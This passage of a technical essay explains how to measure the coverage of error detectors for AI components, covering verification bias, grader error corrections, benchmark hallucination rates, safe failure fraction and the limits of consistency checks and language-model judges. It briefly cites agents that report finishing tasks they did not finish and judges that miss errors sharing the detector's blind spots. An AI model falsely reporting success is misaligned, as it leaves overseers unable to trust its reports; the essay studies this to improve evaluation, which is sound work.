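The flags contain no information about m. Here, 60 percent of them are correct, whether 20 errors were missed or 2,000. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of labels that AI assigns to economic data, notes that validations usually report this share of correct flags and omit the miss rate. The study examined a label for remote work in job advertisements, which was wrongly attached to fewer than 1 percent of the advertisements for non-remote jobs but missed 50 to 59 percent of those for remote jobs, depending on pay.

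### Verification bias

The mistake behind the 90 percent figure is called verification bias in medical research. It arises when a test result influences who gets the definitive examination. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is abnormal, so researchers learn little about the cancers that the blood test misses.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have the disease. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that the disease is as common in all patients with a given scan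 result as in those who had a biopsy. That gives about 67 cases among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The corrected estimate is that the scan detected 67 of 117 cases, or 57 percent.

The coverage formula above is the same correction, applied when engineers check every flagged output. The correction works only if the checked outputs are typical of their group. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, call this the missing-at-random assumption. A random sample of unflagged entries satisfies it by design, but complaints don't, because technicians are more likely to notice a limit of 160 bar than one of 19 bar.

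Flagged and unflagged entries also have to be checked equally well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, warns that a test looks better than it is when positive results get a better reference examination than negative ones. At the plant, this would happen if an engineer reread the whole report for each flagged entry but only glanced at the unflagged ones.

The correction is also fragile when few misses are observed. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, finding one diseased patient among the 40 instead of two would raise the corrected figure from 77 to 87 percent, and finding none would raise it to 100. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100 percent sensitivity after correction. The study had found no missed cases among the patients it examined, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70 percent. A large study has the same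 problem if it verifies few negatives. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients, verified about a tenth of them, and repeated the verification five times on the same data. The corrected accuracy score, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, while the true value was 0.75.

### How many errors a claim requires

A sample without any misses still supports a claim, and the strength of the claim depends on the number of errors in the sample. If true coverage is c, the detectors catch all of n independent errors with probability cⁿ. To claim a coverage of at least c with 95 percent confidence, engineers need an n large enough that such a clean result would have been unlikely at any lower coverage:

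cⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln c

For the three grades that IEC 61508 uses for diagnostic techniques, this gives:

| Coverage claimed | Errors needed if none is missed | Errors needed if one is missed | Outputs to judge if 2% are wrong and none is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 300 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 1,450 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 14,950 |

The last column gives averages because the number of errors in a random sample varies. The number of judged outputs needed also grows as the model improves. If only one output in a thousand is wrong, a claim of 99 percent coverage requires about 299,000 judged outputs, so detectors are hardest to test on the most reliable components.

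The calculation treats the errors as independent. Fifty errors from the inspector whose sixes look like nines are little more useful for estimating coverage than one or two, because the detectors will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none. The engineers need errors from many inspectors to reach the numbers in the table.

### Sampling by detector score

Many detectors score each entry and flag those that pass a threshold. Entries just below the threshold are usually wrong more often than entries far below it, so engineers can learn more from the same number of checks by dividing the unflagged entries into groups, or strata, by score and checking a larger share of those near the threshold.

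Suppose 700 of the 9,700 unflagged entries have scores near the threshold, and 20 percent of these are wrong, compared with 0.6 percent of the other 9,000. The two groups then contain 140 and 54 errors, for the same total of 194 as before. A simple random sample of 500 entries estimates this total with a standard error of about 61. If the engineers instead check 150 of the entries near the threshold and 350 of the rest, and scale up each group's error count separately, the standard error falls to about 44. A simple random sample would need roughly 1,000 entries to match that.

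The gain depends on how well the scores separate correct results from incorrect ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for false successes, which are runs where an agent reports finishing a task but hasn't. The highest-scoring tenth of runs contained 72 percent of the false successes, and half of the runs in that tenth were false successes. These figures imply that about 2 percent of the remaining runs were also false successes, which reviewers who read only the top tenth would miss.

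*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without fixed strata. The image-sharing company Pinterest has run it daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that even the safest-looking items can be drawn. Each sampled item is then weighted in inverse proportion to that chance, so a rarely drawn item stands for many others. If the risk score becomes less accurate, the confidence interval widens but the estimate stays unbiased.

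Small numbers remain a problem in both versions. In the plant's stratified sample, the engineers can expect only two errors among the 350 low-scoring entries, which the detector rated least likely to contain errors. Each of the two stands for about 26 missed errors.

### Graders who make mistakes

The example so far assumes that the engineers are always right about which entries are wrong. Suppose the detectors catch 90 percent of errors. They have caught 180 and missed about 19, which is 0.2 percent of the unflagged entries. The graders who check the unflagged entries recognise every error, but they also wrongly reject 1 percent of the correct entries, perhaps because they look at the wrong line of the report. Scaled up to all 9,700 unflagged entries, their verdicts give an estimate of 19 real misses plus about 97 correct entries counted as misses. Estimated coverage is then 180/(180 + 19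 + 97), or 61 percent.

A grader who is right 99 percent of the time has made good detectors look mediocre, because there are 500 correct unflagged entries for every wrong one. Dobi and colleagues make the same calculation for their language-model graders. When 0.1 percent of content breaks a policy and the grader wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false.

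A one percent error rate may be realistic for reading a number off a page, but it is optimistic for harder judgements. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) compares three human annotators' labels with expert judgements of whether each of 1,000 chatbot responses was toxic. The annotators wrongly marked between 7 and 20 percent of the harmless responses as toxic.

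A second check of each rejected entry can correct the graders' mistaken rejections. In a sample of 500, the graders would reject about six entries, one of them rightly, and an expert can reread six reports in an afternoon. But this check doesn't find wrong entries that the graders accept.

Errors that the graders also overlook have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. In the first example, the detectors missed 194 errors. If the graders overlook half of these because the same smudged digits also mislead people, they report 97 misses, and coverage appears to be 65 percent instead of 48. If the grader is the same language model as the detector, with much the same prompt, it may overlook nearly all of them and report coverage close to 100 percent.

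### Correcting for the graders' error rates

If the graders' error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease surveys removes their effect on average. Let θ be the true share of unflagged entries that are wrong, r the share of wrong entries that graders reject, and f the share of correct entries that they wrongly reject. The share they reject in total is

a = rθ + f(1 − θ)

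and solving for θ gives

θ = (a − f) / (r − f)

In the example with 19 real misses, a is about 1.2 percent, f is 1 percent and r is 100 percent. The formula gives 0.2 percent, and coverage is 90 percent again.

In practice the engineers have to estimate f, and a small error in f can change the coverage estimate a lot. If they test the graders on 2,000 entries known to be correct and the graders reject 20, the 95 percent interval for f runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 percent. Coverage could then be anywhere from 76 to 100 percent, even if the 1.2 percent were exact. The estimate is this sensitive when real misses are rarer than the graders' mistakes, because the formula then subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

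*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that judge other models' answers. People label a small calibration set to measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and the judge labels everything else. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both sets. In one example, the judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width is useful for comparing chatbots, but it is too wide to determine whether 0.2 or 2 percent of unflagged entries are wrong.

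Lee and colleagues also asked when using a judge is better than just having people label a random sample. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, though one judge did on an easier benchmark. The judge has to be more accurate when errors are rare. By their formula, if 2 percent of outputs are wrong, it has to be right more than 98 percent of the time on both correct and wrong outputs.

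A related method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the small labelled set. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that such methods can at best halve the number of ground-truth labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. It also showed that high agreement with the truth does little to protect the estimate from bias. A judge that agrees on 99 percent of outputs can still shift the estimated error rate by one percentage point either way, which is 97 entries at the plant. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels in every test, because the methods became unstable with fewer.

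Using one calibration set for several models can reverse their ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with a shared calibration set put it 33 points behind (confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an r − f of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by r − f, so a small value magnifies any calibration error. A refined form of prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points rather than 4.8.

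An estimate of coverage needs human labels on the component's own unflagged outputs. A judge's error rate on mistakes that one detector has already missed may be quite different from its error rate on ordinary outputs or on another model's outputs.

### Estimates without ground truth

Some methods try to do without a trusted reference. A latent-class model treats the truth about each output as an unobserved, or latent, variable and infers the error rates of several imperfect tests from how often they agree. Hui and Walter introduced the best-known version in 1980. With coverages s₁ and s₂, false alarm rates f₁ and f₂, and a share p of wrong outputs, the probability that two detectors both flag an output is

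s₁s₂p + f₁f₂(1 − p)

The other three combinations of results have similar expressions. Because the four probabilities add up to one, a single batch of outputs gives only three independent figures for five unknowns. A second batch with a different share of errors adds three figures but only one unknown, so the engineers have six figures for six unknowns and can solve the equations.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies the method to animal disease, lists the method's assumptions. The share of positive cases must differ between the two populations, and each test must perform equally well in both. Among cases with the same true status, the result of one test must also not help predict the result of the other. If the plant used typed and handwritten reports as its two populations, the first assumption would hold because handwriting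 causes more errors. The second would not, because in the earlier example the checks caught 90 percent of the errors in typed reports and only 60 percent in handwritten ones. The third fails if a smudged digit causes both detectors to give the wrong result.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five medical tests, four of which tended to err on the same patients. Models that ignored this gave biased estimates of the tests' accuracy. Treating the fifth test, which missed about a third of cases, as a perfect reference also caused large errors, because the other tests' correct positive results on those cases counted as false alarms. They recommend allowing for dependence between tests even when researchers are unsure it exists, since doing so reduces precision only slightly.

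Such a model still has to assume a particular form of dependence. Chen and colleagues proved that if the errors of a panel of language models may be related in any way, their votes alone give no information about how many items are truly positive. Models whose answers have no connection with the truth could produce any pattern of votes, so every share of positives from 0 to 100 percent fits the data. In their toxicity data, 14 percent of the truly toxic responses received no vote from any of three models.

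Outside evidence about the graders narrows the range. Suppose graders reject 1.2 percent of the unflagged entries, and separate tests on unflagged entries show that they recognise at least 80 percent of wrong ones and wrongly reject at most 1 percent of correct ones. The bounds in Chen and colleagues then imply that between 0.2 and 1.5 percent of the unflagged entries are wrong. Coverage is therefore between 55 and 90 percent, before allowing for sampling error. This range is wide, but it holds however closely the graders' mistakes are related.

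Capture-recapture is a simpler method. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same idea for misprints in 1975. If two proofreaders find a and b errors, of which c are the same, the total is about ab/c. If the second reader found three quarters of the errors the first reader found, the second reader probably found three quarters of all errors. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. It also explains that false matches distort the count, so engineers should include only confirmed errors.

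If one detector catches 180 real errors and a second catches 150, with 135 caught by both, the estimated total is 180 × 150/135, or 200, and the first detector's estimated coverage is 90 percent. But suppose there are 374 errors, and 174 of them are of a kind that neither detector can recognise, such as a limit copied correctly from an outdated report. Those 174 errors don't affect the three counts, so the estimated total can still be 200, even though the first detector's true coverage is 180/374, or 48 percent.

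Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. Repeated answers from one model do not replace a second opinion either. The smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accepted 79 percent of wrong answers on one benchmark, so a majority vote over its repeated answers would usually confirm the error. Two detectors that work in different ways, such as a text search and a human reader, are a better pair for capture-recapture than two language models, although both may still fail on a smudged page.

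### Sources of ground truth, from strongest to weakest

Engineers therefore need at least some outputs whose truth they know by better means. Sources of this truth differ in how often they are wrong and in how likely they are to share the detector's mistakes. From best to worst on those two criteria, they are the state of a program or simulator, formal proof, a panel of experts, later events in the real world, and another model.

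The state of a program or simulator can serve as ground truth. If an agent's task is to change a database record, a script can compare the record with the required value afterwards, without relying on the agent's account of what it did. Engineers also have ground truth when they write the inspection reports themselves or plant errors in them, because they know every correct limit in advance. But a script checks only what its author thought of. It will pass an agent that sets the right limit and also deletes the neighbouring record, unless someone wrote a test for that. A simulator also provides no ground truth for kinds of report that its designers left out.

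**Formal proof.** A proof checker such as Lean mechanically verifies every step of a mathematical argument, so it rejects invalid steps, however persuasive. It can't establish that the formal statement means what people intended. For example, a program may provably enter the highest pressure mentioned in a report when the plant needed the highest permitted pressure. The main reason to put proof second is that few everyday tasks have a formal statement.

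An expert panel can judge outputs that no script can, but experts disagree, and a coverage figure based on their judgement should state by how much. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), annotators rated how unethical an agent's conduct was on a scale from 0 to 5. Their agreement averaged 0.469, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group would have produced different numbers, and that extending the test to newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because three engineers who all believe in an outdated rule will agree and be wrong.

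**Later outcomes** can prove that particular errors got through, but they seldom give a usable count of all of them. If a vessel bursts below its recorded limit, that may settle whether the entry was wrong. Most wrong limits never lead to such an event, because the pressure doesn't rise that far or a technician quietly corrects the entry. Outcomes also have several causes, so an accident can follow a good entry. And they become known selectively, as the 20 complaints did, which reintroduces verification bias.

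**Another language model** can grade all 9,700 unflagged entries overnight, but it is the source most likely to miss what the detector missed. Its labels can also be mistaken for human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 sets of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores had labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement figures measure agreement with a model, as the paper acknowledges.

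Some tasks have no agreed right answer. If the component also advises whether a corroded vessel can wait until the next shutdown, competent engineers may disagree, and better measurement won't resolve the disagreement. It is then unclear even which way a grader is biased. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting a judge for its preference for long summaries made its rankings worse on one dataset, because the human graders had also scored longer summaries higher.

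Coverage for such a task depends on the voting rule, which sets how many reviewers must reject a recommendation for it to count as an error. Suppose three engineers review a sample of 500 from 9,700 unflagged recommendations. All three reject 4 of them, at least two reject 10, and at least one rejects 25. If the detectors have caught 180 errors under every rule, scaling the sample up to all 9,700 gives coverage of 70, 48 or 27 percent, respectively. The coverage figure can't be interpreted without the rule, and the plant has to choose the rule before it sees the results.

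## Benchmark records that separate abstentions from wrong answers

Factual questions avoid much of this trouble because, when a question has one short answer known in advance, examiners can mark every output, including those that no detector would flag. But the published results of many such tests give only the share of correct answers, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. Calculating a safe failure fraction (SFF) requires separate counts of the two, which a few benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) provide.

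### How AA-Omniscience grades an answer

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An AI agent drew the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The model under test has no access to a search engine or documents. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

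A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. A reply of 24.8 is correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply of 25 is partially correct because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the grade is "not attempted".

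With p partially correct answers, i incorrect answers and a abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, gives the same definition.

The conversion to SFF takes one step. Count an abstention as a safe failure and a wrong answer as a dangerous one. No external detector checks the replies, so there are no detected dangerous failures, and

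SFF = (p + a) / (p + i + a) = 1 − hallucination rate

The formula counts partially correct answers as safe, though some could be dangerous. Rounding 24.8 to 25 does no harm in a quiz, but rounding a pressure limit of 15.5 bar to 16 might. The formula also counts every wrong answer as dangerous, even one that errs on the safe side. The benchmark can't show which of these errors would be dangerous because its questions don't belong to any safety function. An abstention on the benchmark is always a failure of some kind because every question has an answer, but at the plant, "no limit found" is the correct output for a report that contains no limit.

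An abstention could also count as the model detecting its own error. SFF would stay the same, since it includes safe failures and detected dangerous failures equally, but diagnostic coverage would rise from zero to the value of SFF. Anyone who reports coverage from such a benchmark therefore has to say how they classified the abstentions.

Two multiple-choice tests in Artificial Analysis's Decision Index v2 (2026) also let the model say it doesn't know or decline to answer, with ten different wordings of that option. Varying the wording is sensible because a model might readily choose "I don't know" but overlook "none of these can be determined", which would make its apparent SFF depend on the phrasing.

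### Rates from autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November rates for two OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's two Gemini models.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | SFF with no external detector |
|---|---|---|---|
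| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | 96% |

The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The labels differ between companies, and "high" is Argon's highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A plant that runs a model at low effort to save money can't assume these rates apply. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 35 points for Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort and 58 at max on its broader Intelligence Index, though that index covers much more than factual recall.

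These rates can change quickly between models from the same company. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 percent on the original questions. That is an SFF of 12 percent, compared with 96 percent for Argon.

The current version has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Argon answered 48 percent correctly, so its rate of 4 percent means about 60 wrong answers among the remaining 1,560 questions. Sampling error alone gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 5 percent. Grading errors could matter more, because only about two of Argon's answers per hundred questions are marked wrong, and a grader that wrongly rejected 1 percent of its other replies would account for half of those.

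Under the architectural table for Type B devices, a safe failure fraction of 96 percent would allow a single component to serve a SIL 2 function, and 89 percent would allow a SIL 1 function. These levels are only maximums. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) explain in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* that hardware gets the lower of two levels, one from this table and one from its calculated probability of failure. Even if each quiz question counted as a demand and every abstention were harmless, Argon's error rate of 2 percent would be in the range for SIL 1. The comparison is also artificial, because the levels in the table are for random hardware failures and the quiz does not represent the operational profile of any plant.

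### Equal danger, unequal fractions

Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, abstains on 100 and gets 200 wrong. Its SFF is 100/300, or 33 percent. Model B answers 400 correctly, abstains on 400 and also gets 200 wrong, for an SFF of 400/600, or 67 percent. B's SFF is twice as high, although both models give 200 wrong answers. B's answers are also less trustworthy, since a third of them are wrong, compared with 22 percent of A's.

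Real models show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.1, at max effort, answers 68 percent of the current questions correctly and has a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 46. It therefore gets 22 percent wrong, and its SFF is about 31 percent. Jackson and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much weaker model, on the original questions in 2025. It got 16 percent right and had a hallucination rate of 26 percent, which also works out to 22 percent wrong, but its SFF was 74 percent. The two question sets differ somewhat, so the match is not exact, but Haiku's higher SFF does not show that it is the safer source of facts.

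Learning more answers can even lower SFF. If model A learned the answers to half the questions it now abstains on, it would have 750 right answers, 50 abstentions and the same 200 wrong answers. Its SFF would fall from 33 to 20 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions a model that always replies "I don't know" and so makes no errors, which would give it an SFF of 100 percent.

The net score is harder to inflate in this way because abstentions earn nothing, but it can still be inflated. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. They consider this rare in practice, as even the model that abstained most often attempted 42 percent of the questions.

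### The same dispute in hardware

Reliability engineers Lundteigen and Rausand raised this objection in 2006, long before anyone applied SFF to language models, and added that the standards probably did not intend to reward extra safe failures. In *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009), they drew on examples from offshore oil and gas and concluded that limits on architecture may be necessary to compensate for systematic failures, but that SFF, which they called "an unnecessary concept", should not determine those limits.

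The 2010 edition solved part of the problem by excluding failures that have no effect on the safety function. exida's *Analysis of Architectural Constraints Applied to an ERC Assembly*, a paper on an emergency release coupling, notes that the first and second editions' calculations differ. For a language model, the exclusion would remove trivial faults such as a misplaced space in an entry, but not abstentions. An abstention has an effect because it withholds the entry and hands the task to a person, so model B would keep its 67 percent.

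Defenders of SFF distrust calculated failure rates, which is also the reason for the architectural limits. Without those limits, according to exida's *Back to Basics 15 Architectural Constraints*, someone could claim a ten-million-fold reduction in risk from a single set of equipment. SFF helps because it is a ratio. If every failure rate in the transmitter's analysis were ten times too low, its calculated probability of failure on demand would also be ten times too low, but its SFF would still be 85 percent.

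Adding 1,000 easy questions that both models answer correctly to the benchmark would halve their wrong answers per question, from 20 to 10 percent, without making either model any better. SFF would not change, because its formula excludes correct answers. The questions in AA-Omniscience were chosen to be hard, and the current version omits those that had become too easy. Such choices strongly affect the number of wrong answers per question. SFF is less sensitive to them and describes what a model tends to do when it doesn't know the answer.

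That is a good reason to use SFF when comparing how readily two models guess, but it doesn't answer the objection about safety.

### Adding an external detector

Now suppose that an external detector catches half of the wrong answers and the system withholds whatever the detector flags. In general,

SFF = 1 − hallucination rate × (1 − DC)

where DC is the detector's coverage. With a coverage of 50 percent, SFF rises from 41 to about 70 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 50 to 75 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 89 to about 94 for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 96 to 98 for Gemini 4 Argon.

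Assuming the same coverage for all four is optimistic. Argon's few wrong answers are those on which it failed to abstain, so a detector that relies on the model's own confidence may miss most of them.

The detector can also flag correct answers by mistake. The table shows the results for model A if the detector flags none of the correct answers, and if it flags 5 percent of them. Withholding a correct answer is a safe failure, like a needless shutdown.

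| Per 1,000 questions | SFF | Wrong answers delivered | All answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 33% | 200 | 900 |
| Model B alone | 67% | 200 | 600 |
| Model A with detector, no false alarms | 67% | 100 | 800 |
| Model A with detector, 5% false alarms | 70% | 100 | 765 |

Model A with the better detector has the same SFF as model B alone, but delivers half as many wrong answers and a third more answers in total. The worse detector's false alarms raise SFF by three points even though they only withhold 35 correct answers, so an engineer who compared the two detectors by SFF would choose the worse one.

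In some work it is better for a model to try and fail than to abstain. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might not work are useful in tasks such as coding new features. The two kinds of error differ largely in how easy they are to detect. If a program has good tests, they usually catch a faulty attempt, which wastes a few minutes, but there may be no test that would catch a made-up fact.

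### When an abstention is dangerous

Counting abstentions as safe assumes that no harm occurs while the question goes unanswered. Walsch (2015), in *Safety Architectures*, distinguishes fail-safe systems, which can simply switch off, from fail-operational systems, which have to keep working, if necessary in a degraded state. A component that fills in pressure limits for later use belongs to the first group. One that advises a clinician on the maximum drug dose for a rapidly deteriorating patient is closer to the second. Whether an abstention does harm in that case depends on how soon the clinician can get the figure elsewhere, which may take a minute if a pharmacist is in the room.

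Agents can also stop between steps that belong together. For example, an agent may have to change a vessel's limit in both the maintenance system and the shutdown controller. If it becomes unsure and stops after updating only the first, the two systems hold different limits, and technicians may rely on either. It could have stopped safely before the first change or after the second. Database transactions handle this problem for records by undoing all the changes unless every one succeeds, but they can't recall an email or reopen a valve. A benchmark of single questions can't measure how often an agent stops partway through such a task.

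If one abstention in ten does harm, model A has 210 dangerous failures per 1,000 questions and model B has 240. B becomes the more dangerous model, yet its SFF is still twice as high, at 60 percent against 30. If every abstention does harm, A has 300 dangerous failures and B has 600, but both have an SFF of zero.

Abstentions can also lead to errors, because technicians have to fill in the blank fields by hand. If they enter one limit in a hundred wrongly, model A's abstentions lead to one additional error and model B's to four.

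### Figures to report beside the fraction

The most important figure to report beside SFF is the number of undetected wrong answers that reach the user per demand, which corresponds to the probability of failure on demand in hardware. This figure should also include any dangerous abstentions. The other figure to report is availability, here the share of demands on which the system delivers an answer. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether a supplier had reduced wrong answers to almost nothing by letting the model abstain nearly all the time.

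The published scores are enough to work out most of this for four models. Partially correct answers and abstentions share a column because the hallucination rate does not separate them. Availability is therefore at least the sum of the first two columns.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partially right or no answer | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 89% |
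| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 31% |

Argon has a higher SFF than Carbon, but per 1,000 questions Carbon gives about 100 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. If partial answers and abstentions do little harm, Carbon is the better choice as long as one wrong answer does less harm than four right answers do good. A wrong pressure limit that could burst a vessel plainly does more harm than that, so Argon is preferable there despite its blank fields. For a first draft that an engineer will check line by line, Carbon probably saves more work.

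## Detectors tested on errors that models actually make

The last section assumed that the external detector had 50 percent coverage. To measure coverage, researchers have to use errors that a model made on its own and check the unflagged outputs as well as the flagged ones. Few studies do both. Many published figures that look like coverage measure something else, such as how well a detector ranks answers or how many errors passed one check.

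### Consistency checks across repeated samples

A consistency check flags an answer when the model's repeated replies disagree. The best-known version, semantic entropy, groups the replies by meaning, so that "16 bar" and "a limit of 16 bar" count as one answer. If a share pᵢ of the replies falls into group i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If seven of ten replies give the answer 16 and the other three give 19, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten replies are identical, the entropy is zero. The system flags an answer when its entropy exceeds a threshold.

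The weakness is that all ten replies may give the same wrong answer, 19. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and classed the error as self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the original answer. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. To establish ground truth, they had a language model judge whether each reply matched a reference answer.

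Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy. An error the model repeats every time has an entropy near zero, and so does a correct answer it repeats every time, so no threshold can separate them.

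These scores don't estimate coverage, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and a working detector uses one. The researchers also tested the two kinds of error in separate sets of equal size, so the results don't reflect how common each kind is. If 60 percent of a component's errors vary between samples, and the check catches 80 percent of those at the chosen threshold and practically none of the rest, coverage is about 48 percent. In the Qwen and Llama model families, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, which suggests that consistency checks catch a smaller share of a better model's errors.

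Internal signals do better on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and it scored between 0.69 and 0.86. Adding a probe on a second model given the same answer raised the scores to between 0.79 and 0.93. The plant can run an open model as the second one, even if the first is available only as an online service. However, both probes need labelled errors for training.

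### Language-model judges

The coverage of a language-model judge depends heavily on the material it receives. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that assistants wrote from retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages did not include the cost, although one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. A judge that received only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it flagged the answer when it also received the passages.

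Human annotators marked the errors in RAGTruth without regard to any detector's flags, so the data avoid verification bias. Kumar and colleagues found that access to the source raised a judge's recall, the share of marked errors it found, by 32 percentage points. In another comparison, a judge with the source found 91.5 percent of the errors, while a small model that only checks whether a statement follows from a text found 92.7 percent with a quarter fewer false alarms. A more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source. On a second collection, the researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct items left alone. The best judge without the source scored 0.59, and the worst judge with it scored 0.78.

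The recall figures estimate coverage only for errors that a reader can find by comparing an answer with its source. They would not cover an outdated inspection report that was copied correctly. False alarms are also a serious problem. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. At that rate, a plant that held back every entry with a complaint would probably hold back most of its correct entries.

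False alarms do more harm if the model revises its work in response. In an instruction-following test, when Kumar and colleagues gave the model reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84 to 70 percent. Telling the model to revise without giving it a report raised the share to 87 percent.

Coverage is much lower when a model checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on five sets of questions about medical images, using the datasets' reference answers as ground truth. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers, for a coverage of 29 percent. Each model had the image in front of it, so a missing source doesn't explain the low coverage. When a model solved the problem again without seeing its wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong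 answer 79 percent of the time.

A judge's coverage also depends on its prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested a judge on planted errors and found that it detected between 31 and 79 percent of missing premises, depending on the prompt's wording, at the same false alarm rate of 20 percent. Detection also reached 90 percent, but with false alarms on half of the correct reasoning. An engineer should therefore apply a coverage figure only to a judge with the same prompt, the same documents and the same kind of error to find, rather than to language-model judges in general.

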